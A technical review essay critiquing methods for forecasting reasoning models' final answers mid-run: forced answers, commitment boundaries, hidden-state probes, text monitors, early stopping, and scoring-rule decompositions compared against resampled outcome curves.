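A forced answer that has stopped changing may still be able to change. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced Qwen3 models to answer after every sentence of reasoning. For Qwen3-4B, the forced answer changed in only 32% of queries, averaged over multiple-choice questions, mathematics, search queries and the choice of a tool. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. They call this text "post-decision", but by "decision" they mean only that the forced answer had stopped changing.

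Even if a forced answer never becomes more stable, a run will usually end with a stretch in which it doesn't switch. Suppose the answer has a 10% chance of switching after each of 50 sentences. The run will end with an average of about nine sentences without a switch. An analyst who treats the last switch as the point of decision will then conclude that the model decided, on average, with about 18% of its reasoning left. Ballon and colleagues found that forced answers switched less often as reasoning went on in MMLU-Pro, but that the rate stayed roughly constant through most of the run on GPQA-Diamond. On hard questions, then, part of the stable stretch after the last switch may be due to chance. Resampling the reasoning from just after that switch would show how much.

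Datta and colleagues also counted about three brief reversals per run on multiple-choice and numerical questions, where the forced answer changed for up to three sentences and then changed back. They filter these out by accepting a new answer only after it has lasted for a set number of sentences. This is sensible if forcing causes the reversals, for example by cutting the run off in the middle of an argument about one option, but it would be a mistake if some of them mark points where the run could have ended with the other answer. Forced answers alone can't distinguish these two cases.

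### The commitment boundary

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* looks for the largest rise in confidence rather than the last change. The researchers sampled runs from GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on two mathematics benchmarks (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), a set of logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and GPQA-Diamond. After each sentence $i$ they forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises this confidence the most:

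$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

Every run has a largest rise in confidence, so a boundary is informative only if that rise is much larger than the others. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so confidence usually rose in one jump. In all the runs analysed, it then stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final values.

The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma often reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%. Boppana and colleagues found that question difficulty made a large difference, but the two results are hard to compare because this study excluded many easy questions.

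It did so with two filters. The researchers dropped every run where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every run where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. These filters make sense for studying how reasoning produces an answer, but they restrict what the results can show:

- The study can't say how often models know the answer before they start, because it leaves those cases out.
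- Some large rise in confidence is guaranteed, though not that it will happen in a single sentence.
- A run can pass the second filter only if it ends with a probability of at least 0.5 on the correct answer. The sample therefore has almost no runs in which the model had the right answer and later talked itself out of it. Ballon and colleagues found that 7–11% of GPQA-Diamond questions went from a correct forced answer before reasoning to a wrong one at the end.

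The remaining runs show how forced answers can differ from outcomes. Before the boundary, models often passed through what the paper calls mid-guesses, confident forced answers that they later abandoned. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS-20B gave them an average probability of 0.69. Separate runs on the same question tended to share them. In a typical pair, 71% of the mid-guesses that appeared in either run appeared in both. Mid-guesses also came at similar points in the reasoning. If a model regularly passes through the same wrong answer on its way to the right one, a forced answer at that point will be wrong even though most restarts may well end correctly. Because of the filters, though, nobody knows how many runs got stuck at the wrong answer.

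#### Corrupting the numbers

The researchers tested whether the text after the boundary matters by changing numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on AIME 2025, a set of competition math problems. They added or subtracted up to 5 from a randomly chosen share of the numbers, then forced the model to answer again. With 20% of the numbers changed, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when the changes came before the boundary and 95% when they came after it. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

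The comparison is uneven. To test the text before the boundary, the researchers damaged it and deleted everything after it, so the model saw only damaged text. When they tested the text after the boundary, they kept the whole run, so the model could still read an intact derivation that presumably often included the answer. A fairer test would damage the early numbers and keep the later text. If the later reasoning were irrelevant, damaging half its numbers should not have changed 28% of the answers.

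Both tests also force the answer immediately after the damage. If the model could continue, it might correct the altered numbers, or it might use them and reach a different answer. The results are therefore much stronger evidence about what the forced answer depends on than about which answer the model would eventually have given.

#### Detecting the boundary with a probe

Finding the boundary by forcing an answer after every sentence is slow, so the researchers trained attention probes to find it from hidden states. Each probe labels every sentence as having no guess, a mid-guess or the final guess, and marks the boundary when it predicts a final guess twice in a row. The researchers trained the probes on MATH-500 and tested them there and on the other three benchmarks. The table gives the range for those three.

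| Model and test set | Detected | Fired too early | Never fired | Exactly at boundary | Median tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, MATH-500 | 92% | 6% | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, others | 69–97% | 3–20% | 0% | 20–23% | 6–35% |
| Gemma 4 26B, MATH-500 | 62% | 16% | 25% | 15% | 55% |
| Gemma 4 26B, others | 98–99% | 0% | 1–2% | 0–7% | 40–44% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 4% | 48% |
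| Qwen3-14B, others | 78–98% | 0–21% | 0–2% | 4–25% | 5–47% is the delay, 13–55% saved |

The last row also gives the delay, which is the median distance from the boundary to the point where the probe fired. On MATH-500 it was 9% for GPT-OSS-20B, 19% for Qwen3-14B and 30% for Gemma. The paper describes a window of two sentences, but with delays like these, a high detection rate seems to mean only that the probe fired at some point after the boundary. The probes are better at detecting that the boundary has passed than at locating it. The Gemma result on MATH-500 is also uncertain, because an appendix gives a detection rate of 95% for what should be the same probe.

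The probe's training labels came from forced answers, so even a perfect probe would predict when the forced answer becomes final, not how restarts would end. The researchers acknowledge that this limits the whole study, writing that their conclusions concern "the answer the model would commit to if forced".

### Probe, forced answer and text monitor

Boppana and colleagues trained their probes on the answers that runs eventually reached, which brings them closer to the resampled outcome. At each point in a run, they compared three predictions of the eventual answer:

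- the attention probe's forecast;
- the model's forced answer, from the probabilities of the letters A to D;
- the guess of a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the reasoning so far and could reply that it was not yet clear.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from early in the reasoning, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of all three started low and rose together. Boppana and colleagues measure how much faster the monitor's accuracy rises than the probe's, with zero meaning the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.42 on MMLU-Redux and 0.01 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.44 and 0.23, respectively. They call the reasoning on the easier questions "performative" because the model keeps generating reasoning text when its answer is already predictable.

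The size of the gap depends partly on the monitor's instructions, which were not to solve the question itself and to say that the answer was unclear unless the text leaned towards an option. The monitor therefore measures whether the model has revealed its answer, which is narrower than whether a reader could predict it.

The accuracy of the three predictions gives a lower bound on the average resampled probability of the most likely answer, though none of the predictions is itself a resampled probability. A predictor that sees only the prefix can't, on average, be right more often than the most likely answer occurs. DeepSeek-R1's runs were sampled, so the attention probe's 88% accuracy on MMLU-Redux means that this probability averaged at least about 0.88. Many of those outcomes were probably nearly settled for much of the run, though an average can't show which ones.

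The bound works in only one direction, so the linear probe's 32% accuracy on the same runs is not evidence that their outcomes were open. Probes trained on MMLU-Redux reached 68% accuracy on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS-120B. The outcomes may have been more open on GPQA-Diamond, or the probes may have transferred badly.

Forced answers can also become less accurate even as the outcome becomes clearer. In versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the accuracy of forced answers fell in the second half of the reasoning, while the probe's did not. Boppana and colleagues suggest that cutting the reasoning off abruptly leaves smaller models with text unlike what they normally handle, and that the forced answer may rely too heavily on whatever calculation was in progress.

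One of the paper's examples resembles the coat problem. DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. After its reasoning had covered each option, the probe gave a probability of about 0.9 to B, which follows the rules of Python 2. At step 38 the reasoning mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to C. A calibrated probe should be wrong in a tenth of such cases, and this could be one of them. Or the correction could have been likely all along, and the probe may have been tracking the answer the model favored at that point. Restarting the model a hundred times from step 37 would have shown how likely the correction was.

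### Stopping early

If the answer is already fixed, stopping the run early should save computation without reducing accuracy. Boppana and colleagues tested this by ending the run once the probe's confidence reached a threshold and using the probe's prediction as the answer. At a threshold of 95%, stopping early saved 68% of DeepSeek-R1's tokens on MMLU-Redux, with accuracy at 97% of the full-run level. On GPQA-Diamond it saved 33% of tokens, with accuracy at 101% of that level. For GPT-OSS-120B, it saved 61% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 26% on GPQA-Diamond, with accuracy at 95% and 98% of the full-run levels, respectively.

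These savings are useful, but accuracy is a poor test of whether outcomes were settled. Accuracy can stay the same even when answers change, because a run that would have gone from wrong to right can cancel out one that would have gone from right to wrong. Early stopping must have changed some answers to produce the 101% figure. In the commitment-boundary study, stopping at the probe's first "final guess" on MATH-500 cut GPT-OSS-20B's token use by 39% but kept only 89% of its accuracy. Waiting for five "final guesses" in a row kept 98% of its accuracy and cut token use by 26%.

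Early stopping works as well as it does because most checks don't change the answer. In 1,000 runs of Qwen3-1.7B, Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, found that the forced answer was already correct before 43% of the paragraphs that opened with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait". The check left the answer unchanged in 97% of those cases. The checks worth keeping are those that correct a wrong answer. A forced answer doesn't indicate when such a check is coming, but a probe on the hidden states predicted whether one was about to start with an AUROC of 0.84.

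## What a probe forecast can and cannot know

A probe on the hidden states can outperform a forced answer or a reader of the text, but it can't, on average, outperform the exact outcome curve, however well it is trained. The curve reflects everything in the prefix that affects the final answer, and the rest depends on random draws that have not happened yet. A probe can also score very well without detecting how a run differs from others on the same prompt.

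### The best possible forecast

Let $Y$ be 1 if a run ends in a given outcome, such as answer D, and 0 otherwise. Let $o$ be the exact resampled probability of that outcome from the current prefix, $h$ the hidden state that the probe reads, and $f$ its forecast. The model computes $h$ from the prefix, so the best forecast from $h$ is the average of $o$ over all the prefixes that share that state:

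$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid h] = \mathbb{E}[o \mid h]$$

If a state occurs equally often after prefixes with $o = 0.9$ and prefixes with $o = 0.5$, the best forecast from that state is 0.7, which is wrong for both. Hidden states contain thousands of numbers and are rarely identical, but a linear probe uses only a few directions in them. It gives the same forecast for all prefixes whose states match in those directions.

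For a single prefix, the expected Brier score of a forecast $f$ is

$$o(1-f)^2 + (1-o)f^2 = o(1-o) + (f-o)^2$$

and averaging over prefixes gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-Y)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[o(1-o)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-o)^2\bigr]$$

The first term comes from the draws not yet made, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is the mean squared gap between the forecast and the curve. In the coat example, $o$ is 0.6 and the probe's forecast is 0.9, so the terms are 0.24 and 0.09, which add up to the probe's score of 0.33.

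The first term makes probes hard to compare across models. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, trained probes to predict how often Qwen3 models would finish a mathematics problem correctly. The Brier score was 0.157 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.121 for the 14-billion one, and they conclude that calibration improves with model size. But some of the difference may come from the larger model answering more consistently, which would lower the score even if the probe were no better.

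Log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual ending, splits in the same way. With any number of outcomes $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln f(Y)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(o)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{KL}(o \,\|\, f)\bigr], \qquad H(o) = -\sum_a o(a) \ln o(a)$$

where $Y$ is now the outcome itself. In the coat example, the entropy $H(o)$ is 0.67 and the KL divergence is 0.31, for a total of 0.98.

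Both formulas are cases of an identity that Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove for all proper scoring rules, meaning scores that are best on average when the forecaster reports the true probability. Their identity also splits the gap between forecast and curve. Writing $m$ for the best forecast from $h$,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-o)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-m)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(m-o)^2\bigr]$$

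A better probe can reduce the first part, but reducing the second requires different or additional hidden states. Recalibration, which adjusts a probe's forecasts after training, can't recover distinctions the forecasts have lost. In an example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, half the cases have a true probability of 0.9 and half 0.1, and the forecast is always 0.5. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, so recalibration wouldn't change it, but its mean squared gap from the true probability is 0.16.

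In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) define the target at each step of a trajectory as the success rate over many completions re-run from the same prefix. They prove that, for any strictly proper score summed over the steps with positive weights, the only optimal forecast is to report exactly this rate at every step.

The same ceiling applies to a text-only baseline, a predictor given the same text but not the model's hidden states. The model computes its hidden states from the text, so someone with the text, the model's weights and unlimited computing power could work out anything the hidden states reveal about the ending. If a probe beats a text-only baseline, the hidden states make the information easier to extract, but that doesn't mean the text lacked it.

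### When a probe seems to beat the curve

A probe can easily beat the curve on a single run, as the forecast of 0.9 did when the coat run ended in D. But if a probe does better on average over many runs, by more than luck would explain, the comparison is flawed.

One possibility is that the probe's inputs reveal how the run ends. This can happen if the probe pools hidden states from after the forecast point, or if its inputs include the run's total length, which is unknown partway through. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case with a critic, a model that estimates the chance of success at every token. When the critic was given the complete run and its result, its training error fell to zero, but on new data its token-by-token estimates had no correlation with those of the paper's standard critic. The standard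 critic also receives other attempts at the same problem and their results, which is legitimate because those attempts reveal nothing about the draws still to come in the run it is judging.

The curve may also be noisy. An estimate from $S$ restarts has an expected Brier score of $o(1-o)(1+1/S)$ on a fresh run. With 16 restarts and $o = 0.5$, that is 0.266. A probe that is always off by 0.1 scores 0.26, which is slightly better. Under log-loss, the estimated curve's score is infinite if the run ends in an outcome that none of the restarts reached.

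Finally, the runs and the restarts may use different sampling settings. *Forking Fast*, for example, samples continuations at temperature 1 from greedy base paths. In the earlier example with ten tokens of probability 0.9 each, the greedy run always reaches the outcome, although its resampled probability at the start is only 0.35. A probe trained on greedy runs could correctly forecast 1, for a Brier score of 0, while the resampled probability scores 0.42. The probe is then predicting the greedy run's outcome rather than the outcome of a sampled run, and its accuracy isn't limited by random draws because greedy decoding has none.

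### Which tokens has the probe read?

The hidden state at token 51 reflects token 51, but the curve at position 51 is computed from only the first 50 tokens and averages over the possible choices of token 51. The state at token 51 therefore corresponds to the curve at position 52.

In the coat example, the candidates for token 51 were "So", "Now" and "Since", which led to D 40%, 90% and 65% of the time. The curve at position 51 is 0.6. If the model draws "Now", a perfect probe reading the state at token 51 gives D a probability of 0.9. Averaged over the three candidates, the probe's Brier score is 0.19, compared with 0.24 for the curve. The probe scores better only because it has read one more token. On a plot, its jump appears one position before the curve's, which could be mistaken for evidence that the hidden states predict the fork.

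The probe's apparent advantage equals the expected squared change in the outcome-probability curve at that position. It is therefore close to zero where the curve is flat and largest at forks, which researchers usually want to study. With restarts at every sentence, comparing the hidden state at the end of a sentence with restarts from its beginning creates a mismatch of a whole sentence.

Published work differs on whether a forecast at a given token takes that token into account. The state in Manvi and colleagues' critic excludes the token the model is about to draw, as the outcome curve does. The value model in *KARL* (2026), which guides a search agent, reads everything up to and including the current token, as a hidden state does. Zur and colleagues mix the two conventions in their written description. They define the outcome distribution at token $t$ as an average over alternatives to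 that token, then train a probe to predict it from the hidden state over the same token. To predict it perfectly, the probe would have to ignore the effect of the token the model has just read. This matters little where the outcome probabilities barely change between tokens, but at a fork, where one token shifts them sharply, the mismatch penalises a probe for correctly registering the change.

### Across prompts and within a prompt

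Suppose a researcher runs 100 prompts once each and tries to predict which runs will end in D. The probe reads the pre-reasoning position, which is the last token before the model writes any reasoning. The prompts fall into three groups:

| Number of prompts | Probability of D | Expected runs ending in D | Expected other endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.95 | 42.75 | 2.25 |
| 45 | 0.05 | 2.25 | 42.75 |
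| 10 | 0.50 | 5 | 5 |

A perfect probe outputs the exact probability for each prompt. It predicts the ending correctly 95% of the time for 90 of the prompts and 50% of the time for the other ten, so its accuracy is 90.5%. Its AUROC is about 0.95.

If the researcher runs every prompt a second time, the probe gives the same forecast for both runs, because the state at the pre-reasoning position depends only on the prompt. For about 14 of the 100 prompts, one run will end in D and the other will not, and the forecast cannot be used to distinguish them. If the researcher compares only runs of the same prompt, this probe, like any other at that position, has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

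Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that separates the two kinds of prediction:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

AUROC compares pairs of runs with different outcomes, and $\lambda$ is the share of those pairs in which both runs come from the same prompt. With one run per prompt, $\lambda$ is zero, so even a very high AUROC provides no evidence about differences between runs of the same prompt.

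Repeating each prompt a few times barely changes this. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate gets an AUROC of 0.90 overall and 0.50 within each task. AUROC compares pairs of failed and successful attempts, and 18% of the pairs here come from the same task. In one of the paper's datasets, with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, the share is about 0.07%. A predictor based only on task difficulty reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945 across the paper's datasets.

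Bulut tested a real probe this way, using 128 mathematics problems with 256 solutions each from a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe predicted whether the solution would be correct with a pooled AUROC of 0.849. Within individual problems, its AUROC averaged 0.496 across the 22 that had enough right and wrong solutions to compare, and it stayed near 0.5 at every point tested up to token 512.

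A second probe, trained after subtracting each problem's average hidden state, did slightly better, with a within-problem AUROC of 0.556 at token 32. When Bulut trained probes on individual problems, three of the 22 had a strong signal from the fourth token, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of these, the wrong solutions were four to six times shorter than the right ones because the model had answered without reasoning. A probe can therefore distinguish between runs from early hidden states, at least when the model has already started a recognisably different kind of response.

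A within-prompt AUROC near 0.5 may mean that the probe is missing information, or that the runs' chances of success barely differ yet. Suppose that after four tokens, half the runs of a prompt have a 0.55 probability of success and half have 0.45. Even a forecast that gave these exact probabilities would have a within-prompt AUROC of only 0.55. Resampling continuations of several runs from the same token position would show how much their probabilities differ, and so how well any probe could do.

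A probe can better distinguish runs of the same prompt once they have produced different text, though the signal may come from the text itself. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared right and wrong answers to the same question. A probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.740, but a simple predictor based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of pairs. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) sampled ten answers to each question and found that its probe's within-question AUROC was well above chance but below its overall AUROC on every dataset.

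A probe can predict which problems a model will solve but be little help in deciding what to do with a particular run. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied models that reason in hidden vectors instead of text. Across problems, its predictor of eventual correctness had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.86. But for alternative continuations on the same problem, the predictor's scores had a correlation of only about 0.1 with restart-based success rates. Greedy decoding got 42.3% of problems right, and the best of 90 ways of using such predictors to choose among continuations did 0.9 percentage points worse, even though at least one of 16 sampled continuations was correct on 53.3% of problems.

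Stopping failing runs early has the same difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that early stopping saves enough computation to be worthwhile only when the within-task AUROC reaches roughly 0.84 to 0.93, but the monitors they tested early in a run reached only 0.50 to 0.55. The monitors' pooled scores are still useful for deciding which tasks should get more attempts.

### Training on single endings or on resampled probabilities

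A probe can learn resampled probabilities from training labels that are all 0 or 1. If 60% of the prefixes that the probe cannot distinguish end in D, a forecast of 0.6 minimises both the Brier score and log-loss. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the ideal predictor under their value model's training objective gives the true chance that a partial solution will end correctly.

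To train the value model, they took 14 partial solutions per mathematics problem, written by models of four sizes, cut each at four random places, and had a 1.5-billion-parameter model finish each resulting prefix once. The value model therefore estimates the small model's chance of finishing correctly, even when a larger model wrote the prefix. They labelled only the tokens from the cut onward, because another model wrote part of the continuation from any earlier point.

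They also dropped every problem on which all 56 completions failed, about 10% of the total. This inflates the success rates in the training data for the hardest problems that remain. If each completion of a problem has a 1% chance of success, the problem stays in the data 43% of the time, and its observed success rate is then 2.3% on average.

Resampled labels replace the 0 or 1 with a fraction such as 0.6. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, ran each prompt ten times and labelled each run with the share of the other runs that gave the same answer. Excluding the run itself keeps its answer from leaking into its label. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) trains on fractions with cross-entropy, which is the log-loss averaged over the label's probabilities. This is equivalent to training on each restart separately, so a label of 0.6 from 100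 restarts has the same effect as 100 copies of the prefix, 60 labelled D and 40 labelled something else.

*From Static to Dynamic* also says that labels near 0.5 naturally have less influence on training, but this is not generally true. For a probe with a sigmoid output, the gradient is the forecast minus the label. If the forecast is 0.9, a label of 0.5 produces a gradient four times as large in magnitude as a label of 1 does.

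Some work on grading reasoning steps replaces the fraction of restarts that succeed with a hard label, which is 1 if any restart succeeds. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that, after data filtering, hard labels from eight restarts worked much better than fractions. Those labels were used to judge whether a step is correct, and a correct step can still lead to a wrong answer. Hard labels would be a poor choice for forecasting because, with eight restarts, a prefix with a true success rate of 0.2 gets a label of 1 in 83% of cases, so the probe would learn to forecast 0.83.

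With a fixed number of endings $N$, it can be better to spread them over more prefixes than to restart each one repeatedly. Suppose a probe has to learn the average of $o$ over prefixes that look alike to it. With $S$ restarts per prefix, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{S\,\text{Var}(o) + \mathbb{E}[o(1-o)]}{N}$$

which is lowest at $S = 1$. This assumes that each ending costs the same and that the prefixes are independent, for example because they come from different prompts.

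Prefixes from a single run are not independent. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes the labeling method that takes the least compute, which is to copy the final result to every step of the run. This gives a probe thousands of labels from one ending, but the label is the same before and after a fork. Manvi and colleagues say ordinary critics give noisy estimates because they get nearly identical labels for states that represent very different amounts of progress. A probe can still learn about forks from many runs, but restarting one run from several points shows directly where its outcome probability changed.

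Testing a probe against the curve requires more than one ending per prefix, but two can be enough. If $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the results of two independent restarts, neither of them used in training, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-Y_1)(f-Y_2)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f-o)^2\bigr]$$

because the random parts of the two endings cancel on average. In the coat example, the expected product is 0.09, the squared gap between 0.9 and 0.6. A single pair reveals almost nothing about its own prefix, but averaged over thousands of prefixes, such pairs measure how far a probe is from the exact curve without anyone having to estimate the curve itself.

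## How probe forecasts compare with resampled curves

The cleanest way to compare a probe with the outcome curve is to train the probe on one set of questions, restart the model many times from prefixes of its answers to other questions, and measure the gap between the probe's forecast and the curve at each prefix. None of the published comparisons fully meets this standard. Their results range from close agreement within a handful of runs to probes that still predict a high chance of success when almost every restart fails.

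### A probe trained on the curve

Zur and colleagues presented an early comparison at a machine-learning workshop in July 2025 and published the full paper that November. They used Forking Paths Analysis to estimate outcome curves for Llama-3.2 3B Instruct on ten AQuA questions, then trained linear probes with a KL divergence loss to predict the whole outcome distribution from the hidden state at a single token.

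The control was the same kind of probe trained on the hidden states of a different model, Gemma-2 2B Instruct, as it read Llama's text. Gemma's states contain information about the text but not about how Llama processes it. The table gives the average KL divergence on held-out tokens, where lower is better.

| Forecast | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Probe on Llama's states, layer 8 | 0.11 |
| Probe on Gemma's states, layer 8 | 0.19 |
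| All probability on the majority answer | 0.85 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |

If the restarts split 0.6 to 0.4 between two answers, a forecast of 0.8 for the more likely one has a KL divergence of 0.10, and a forecast of 0.85 has 0.18.

The two simple baselines are easy to beat. A forecast that assigns all probability to one answer has infinite KL divergence, with the arguments in the usual order, at any token where a restart ends in a different answer. Its score of 0.85 must therefore depend on smoothing or on reversing the arguments. The equal split's score of 1.53 is more informative. If the outcomes were AQuA's five options, its maximum score would be ln 5, or 1.61, reached only if the outcome was certain at every token. A score of 1.53 would then mean that the outcome was nearly certain at most tokens, so the average loss would depend little on the few tokens where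 the curve was changing.

The choice of test data is a bigger problem. Zur and colleagues held out token positions, apparently from the same runs that supplied the training tokens. Outcome curves are flat over long stretches, so a held-out token usually has almost the same outcome distribution as its neighbours. Copying the value from the nearest training token would be nearly right everywhere except next to a fork. A probe can do something similar, because neighbouring hidden states are similar and Llama's have about 3,000 numbers each, more than the number of tokens in a typical run. The result therefore shows that a probe can fill gaps in an already measured curve. Holding out whole questions would test whether it can also forecast the curve of a new question.

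The Gemma control helps a little, since a probe on Gemma's states could also fill in gaps and still did worse. But Gemma is a smaller model, and its states may be harder for a linear probe to use. The Gemma probe's loss rose in the later layers, while the Llama probe's stayed low. A fairer control would also run the experiment in reverse, using both models' states to forecast Gemma's outcome curves. If each model's states forecast that model's curves better than the other model's states did, differences in general quality could not explain the result.

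### Steering before and after a fork

Zur and colleagues also tested whether steering could change the outcome. To steer towards an answer, they collected 500 runs that ended in it and 500 that did not, and subtracted the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first. They added the resulting vector to the hidden state at a chosen token and at every token generated afterwards, and sampled ten continuations. They measured success as the share of continuations that ended in the target answer, minus the share that would have done so without steering.

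In the question about the resold book, steering towards the correct answer, a 3% profit, worked fairly well until token 114, where the model wrote "loss". Success then fell abruptly to almost nothing, and the outcome curve fell at the same point. Across the tokens of this run, steering success and the resampled probability of the target answer had a correlation of 0.57 on logarithmic scales. The average correlation over four questions was 0.64.

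These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Two curves that each drop once at the same token will correlate strongly even if they are otherwise unrelated, so each run is closer to one observation than to 200. The logarithms also magnify differences between values near zero, which are too small to measure with ten continuations. On all four questions, the model's most common answer appeared in only four to six of ten runs, so the steering results may differ on questions where the model is more consistent.

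A vector that could change the answer before the word "loss" could no longer change it afterward. The experiment shows that outcomes are easier to change while restarts from the same point still lead to different answers. It does not test whether the information the probe uses affects the outcome, because the vector was separate from the probe that forecast the outcome distribution and came from late in the runs, where the answer had probably already appeared in the text.

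### Forecasting success rates

Luo and colleagues tested their probe on new questions. The probe is a small neural network that predicts success rates on mathematics problems. Partway through a solution, the model writes a question about its latest step, and the probe takes as input the last-layer hidden states from before and after that question. For each training label, the researchers gave the model an answer to its question, usually written by another copy of the model, and had it complete the solution five times. The probe is therefore trained to predict the success rate after this exchange, which may differ from the rate found by resampling without it.

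The paper reports two sets of Brier scores for this probe. The set given earlier, which improved from 0.157 to 0.121 with model size, is the better one. The set in an appendix shows no clear improvement with size, at 0.197 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 0.209 for the 4-billion one and 0.195 for the 14-billion one. Always forecasting 0.5 would score 0.25 at worst. The rank correlations between forecast and success rate were only 0.21, 0.27 and 0.36, where 1 would mean that the two put cases in the same order.

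The appendix also states that the probe explained 80% of the variance in the validation labels for the two smaller models. This calculation compares the probe's error with the variance the labels would have if each were 0 or 1. But labels based on five completions can also be fractions, which reduces their variance. If the labels were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a probe that always predicted the average label would appear to explain just over half the variance. The rank correlations are a better guide, and they suggest a weak relationship.

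### Forecasting whether a rerun would agree

Levy and colleagues forecast the chance that a new run of the same prompt would give the same answer as a finished run. This is the resampled probability of that answer before the first token of reasoning, so each finished run has one target value rather than a curve.

Their forecaster starts as a copy of the model it forecasts. It takes the prompt, reasoning and answer as input, and a small added network converts its hidden states into a single number. Training changes the weights of the whole copy, so the forecaster is not a probe on frozen states. The fine-tuned copy computes new states from the finished text, so its success is evidence of what a trained model can learn from that text, whereas a successful probe is evidence about the states the original model computed during the run.

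The researchers also trained versions that separate these possibilities. The table shows rank correlations with the measured rerun rates for OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model.

| Forecaster | Input | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy | Prompt, reasoning, answer | 0.568 |
| Same design, trained from random weights | Prompt, reasoning, answer | 0.477 |
| Frozen model, only the added network trained | Prompt, reasoning, answer | 0.475 |
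| Fine-tuned copy | Prompt only | 0.348 |
| Fine-tuned copy | Prompt and answer | 0.316 |

The forecaster in the third row is effectively a probe, and it did no better than a network that started from random weights and learned only from the text. On this task, using the original model's hidden states had no visible advantage over using its text. The reasoning text clearly helped, since forecasters without it did much worse.

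Knowing the particular model also mattered. For a second model, Qwen3.5-2B, the fine-tuned copy reached a correlation of 0.740, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.224 and 0.267 on the same runs. But the forecasters transferred poorly to new datasets. Those trained for OLMo on two datasets and tested on a third reached correlations of 0.005 to 0.242 before further training. Such a forecaster would need new restarts for each new kind of task, which reduces the compute it saves.

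### Confident probes on failing runs

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) made by far the largest comparison of probes with restarts partway through a run, in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They took runs of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems and divided the reasoning into steps of at least 400 tokens. They restarted the models from the first few steps and then from every second step, usually eight times per step. They counted a prefix as recoverable if more than 10% of restarts from it, or from some later point in the same run, succeeded.

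The main probe read the hidden states up to a given step and predicted whether the run would end correctly. It was well calibrated over all runs. But among the larger model's runs that ended incorrectly, it still gave success a probability of at least 0.5 at the final step for 81% of those that had become unrecoverable partway through and 47% of those that had stayed recoverable to the end.

Only the 81% clearly disagrees with the restarts. A run that stayed recoverable may have had an 80% chance of success and failed by chance, in which case a forecast of 0.8 was right. But for a run that had become unrecoverable, at most about a tenth of the restarts from the end succeeded, so a forecast of 0.5 or more was far too high.

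This is probably because the outcome being forecast is whether the final answer is correct, not what the answer is. Forecasting correctness requires information about both which answer the run is heading for and whether that answer is right. A probe could predict from the hidden states that a run will end in 42 but have no information about whether 42 is correct. A probe for the answer itself might agree closely with the restarts on the same runs.

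The result also depended on how the researchers trained the probe. The main probe scored an unrecoverable run higher than a recoverable one in 76% of comparisons. A second probe, trained on restart success rates for the wrong runs, did so in only 40%. Both used the same hidden states, so probes trained on those states can rank the two kinds of run in either order. The probes also differed in architecture and training schedule, and Subhnil and colleagues don't attribute the reversal to the labels alone.

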